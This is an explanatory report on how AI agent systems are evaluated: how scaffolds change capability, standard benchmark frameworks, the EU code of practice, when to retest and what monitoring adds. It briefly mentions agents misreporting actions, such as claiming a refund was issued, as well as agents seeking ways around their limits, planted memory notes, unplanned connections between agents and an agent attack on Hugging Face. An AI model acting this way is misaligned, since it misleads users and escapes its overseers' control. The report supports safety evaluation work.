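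*More Is Not Always Better* tested a small model with all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on questions that each require several facts. An equation based on the simpler assumption, that the components' effects add up, explained 87% of the variation in performance among combinations left out of the fit. Adding interactions between pairs of components lowered this to 75%, because the more complicated equation fitted noise.

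*ClawsBench* (2026) found the opposite with Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw. Skills alone raised its success rate by 47 points, and a second addition to the scaffold raised it by 54 on its own. Together they raised it by 50 points, far less than the 101-point sum of their separate gains. Either addition brought success to about 55–60%, and the remaining tasks may have been too hard for the model even with both. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combined gain was much closer to the sum of the separate gains.

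A reasonable compromise is to test the ten configurations, use the results to predict those of a few others chosen at random, and then run those too. Five extra configurations would bring the total to 4,500 runs. If the predictions are poor, the old results can't replace new tests. The tester should also include any combination that would be especially dangerous if it worked, because a random choice could easily miss it.

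It also helps to know why a part of the scaffold matters. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Without summaries of earlier work, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, mostly because the record outgrew the context limit, which they had deliberately set low. In ordinary products with the models' full context windows, summarising began in only 2% to 5% of runs. Changing the summariser would therefore probably have little effect on agents that do short tasks, but an operator whose agents work for days should test it again.

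### Three reasons for testing

The best way to use a limited number of runs depends on what the tester needs to decide.

| Purpose | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Scaffold, tools, environment and budget | The model |
| Finding maximum capability | The model and the task | The scaffold, including tools and budget |
| Approving one deployment | The complete system | Requests, users, faults and attacks |

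For the first purpose, Zhu and colleagues propose a standard framework. Benchmark designers would supply the tasks, tools and an environment that resets exactly, and a shared scaffold would handle prompts, memory and tool calls. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare wings under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Each version would be numbered, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions, so the scaffold could improve without making old and new scores look equivalent.

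They object to using a commercial product as the shared scaffold because its developer has adapted it to its own models. ShellBench's results partly support this. All three OpenAI models scored lowest in Anthropic's Claude Code, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had its best score in OpenAI's Codex. A neutral scaffold can also be unfair. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

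Zhu and colleagues defend controlled tests by comparing them to a written exam, arguing that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. This is the weakest part of their case, since Kimi-K2.6 did far better on *SWE-Test* in its developer's scaffold than in a general one. A standard framework is therefore useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but not for ruling out a dangerous capability, which requires testing many scaffolds and leaving a margin for those developed later.

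*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a way to report results rather than a way to run tests. It separates the contributions of the model, the scaffold and the "world" (the workspace and knowledge available to the agent), and asks for details on identity, policy, budget and trace. It audits public reports that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, and finds that they often lack the information needed to judge how much the model contributed. Such a system may have used a program that checks proofs, or started from a problem already divided into smaller steps. Better reporting would expose exaggerated claims about a model, but measuring what one part contributed requires an experiment that changes that part.

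*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a more detailed list, which includes network access, credentials, retries, how often people intervened, and whether the test affected anyone outside it. It also recommends comparing a group of agents with a strong single agent that has the same total budget. METR had no such comparison when it assessed the attack on Hugging Face.

Of these proposals, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is the most useful for approving one deployment. It advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, but to isolate the test from live services. It also advises them to measure both the outcome and how the agent reached it, including whether the agent did what it claimed. For example, a customer-service agent might tell a customer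 that it had issued a refund when it hadn't.

The guidance recommends listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop appearing. Where no absolute standard exists, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same job. Even if an agent completes 300 independent runs without an unacceptable failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The institute also acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare, so its method would be a poor basis for ranking models.

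### What the European rules cover

The safety chapter of the European code of practice covers models with systemic risk, and the European Commission says only a few providers have such models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, people who drafted the chapter said they had expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

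Adding tools or memory doesn't change a model's training compute, so it doesn't move the model across the threshold. A chatbot and an agent that makes payments would have the same status under this test if they ran on the same model. The scaffold matters at the next stage, when the provider evaluates the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, elicitation must match what misusers could do and also fit the model's expected use. Matching misusers requires a search for the best scaffold, while fitting the expected use requires a realistic one.

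Neither requirement covers every product that customers might build. A company that connects the model to its own payment system knows much more than the model's provider about the resulting tools and permissions. Someone therefore needs to test the finished system even if the provider has fully followed the code.

The European Commission explains that the code is voluntary and that providers can show they comply with the Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later. The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and within five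 days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Such incidents happen in running systems, so this duty can bring evidence about scaffolds to the model's provider.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could turn the code into a company policy. It includes trigger points for light and full evaluations, both during development and after release, along with safety margins and open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The document is written for a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence of what any company does. OpenAI's actual framework treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, which is a good reason to repeat the elicitation when scaffolds improve.

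### When to test again

Fully testing a product after every weekly update would be impractical. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests keeping a regression set, a fixed group of tests that evaluators repeat to check whether anything has become worse. It also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a reassessment. Four kinds of change should prompt testing beyond the regression set, because the old tests may not cover the situations these changes create.

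**New tools.** Rodríguez and colleagues found that a tool can give an agent a new ability and also make it refuse less often. Changing how the scaffold presents existing tools can also affect performance. The scaffold Hermes has a feature that makes the model search for its tools. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50.

If an agent keeps notes in memory, its behaviour can change between tests even if its software hasn't. Evaluators should test it with an empty memory and with realistic notes from earlier work, including some that are wrong or that an attacker could have planted.

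An agent allowed to delete files might make the same mistakes, and get the same test score, as one that can only suggest deletions. But each mistake would do more harm, so the acceptable failure rate should depend on the agent's permissions. Removing human approval also removes a check that may have caught errors in the earlier test.

Tests of one agent can't show what happens when hundreds share discoveries or assign each other work. When a scaffold adds agents, the new test should include groups and check for unplanned connections, such as the package server in OpenAI's July tests. Longer runs and larger budgets need similar care because they give even a single agent more time to look for a way around its limits.

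A regression set can miss small changes. With 300 runs before an update, 300 after it, and a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points in either direction. Comparing results task by task would narrow that range somewhat. Small losses can also add up, so ten updates that each lower the score by 2 points would lower it by 20 in total, even if no single comparison looked alarming. Evaluators should therefore compare each version with the last fully tested version as well as with the one just before it.

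### What monitoring adds

Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably miss them. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it. A product with 100,000 runs a day would have about ten cases daily.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare this with medicine, where some side effects emerge only after a drug or vaccine is in wide use. Reports to an American database helped identify heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, leading to a warning and revised dosing advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Monitoring also shows how people use a product. Weidinger and colleagues note that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had considered how people interact with the system.

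Findings from monitoring can improve the next test. In one of their examples, an AI system writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Developers could then test both whether the code runs and whether people can read it. OpenAI similarly turned failures from internal use of its long-running model into new evaluations.

Monitoring can't replace testing, because the first case it detects may already have hurt someone. It also depends on people responding to what they see. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board but let the run continue. A developer also can't monitor most of the systems that others build on its published weights.
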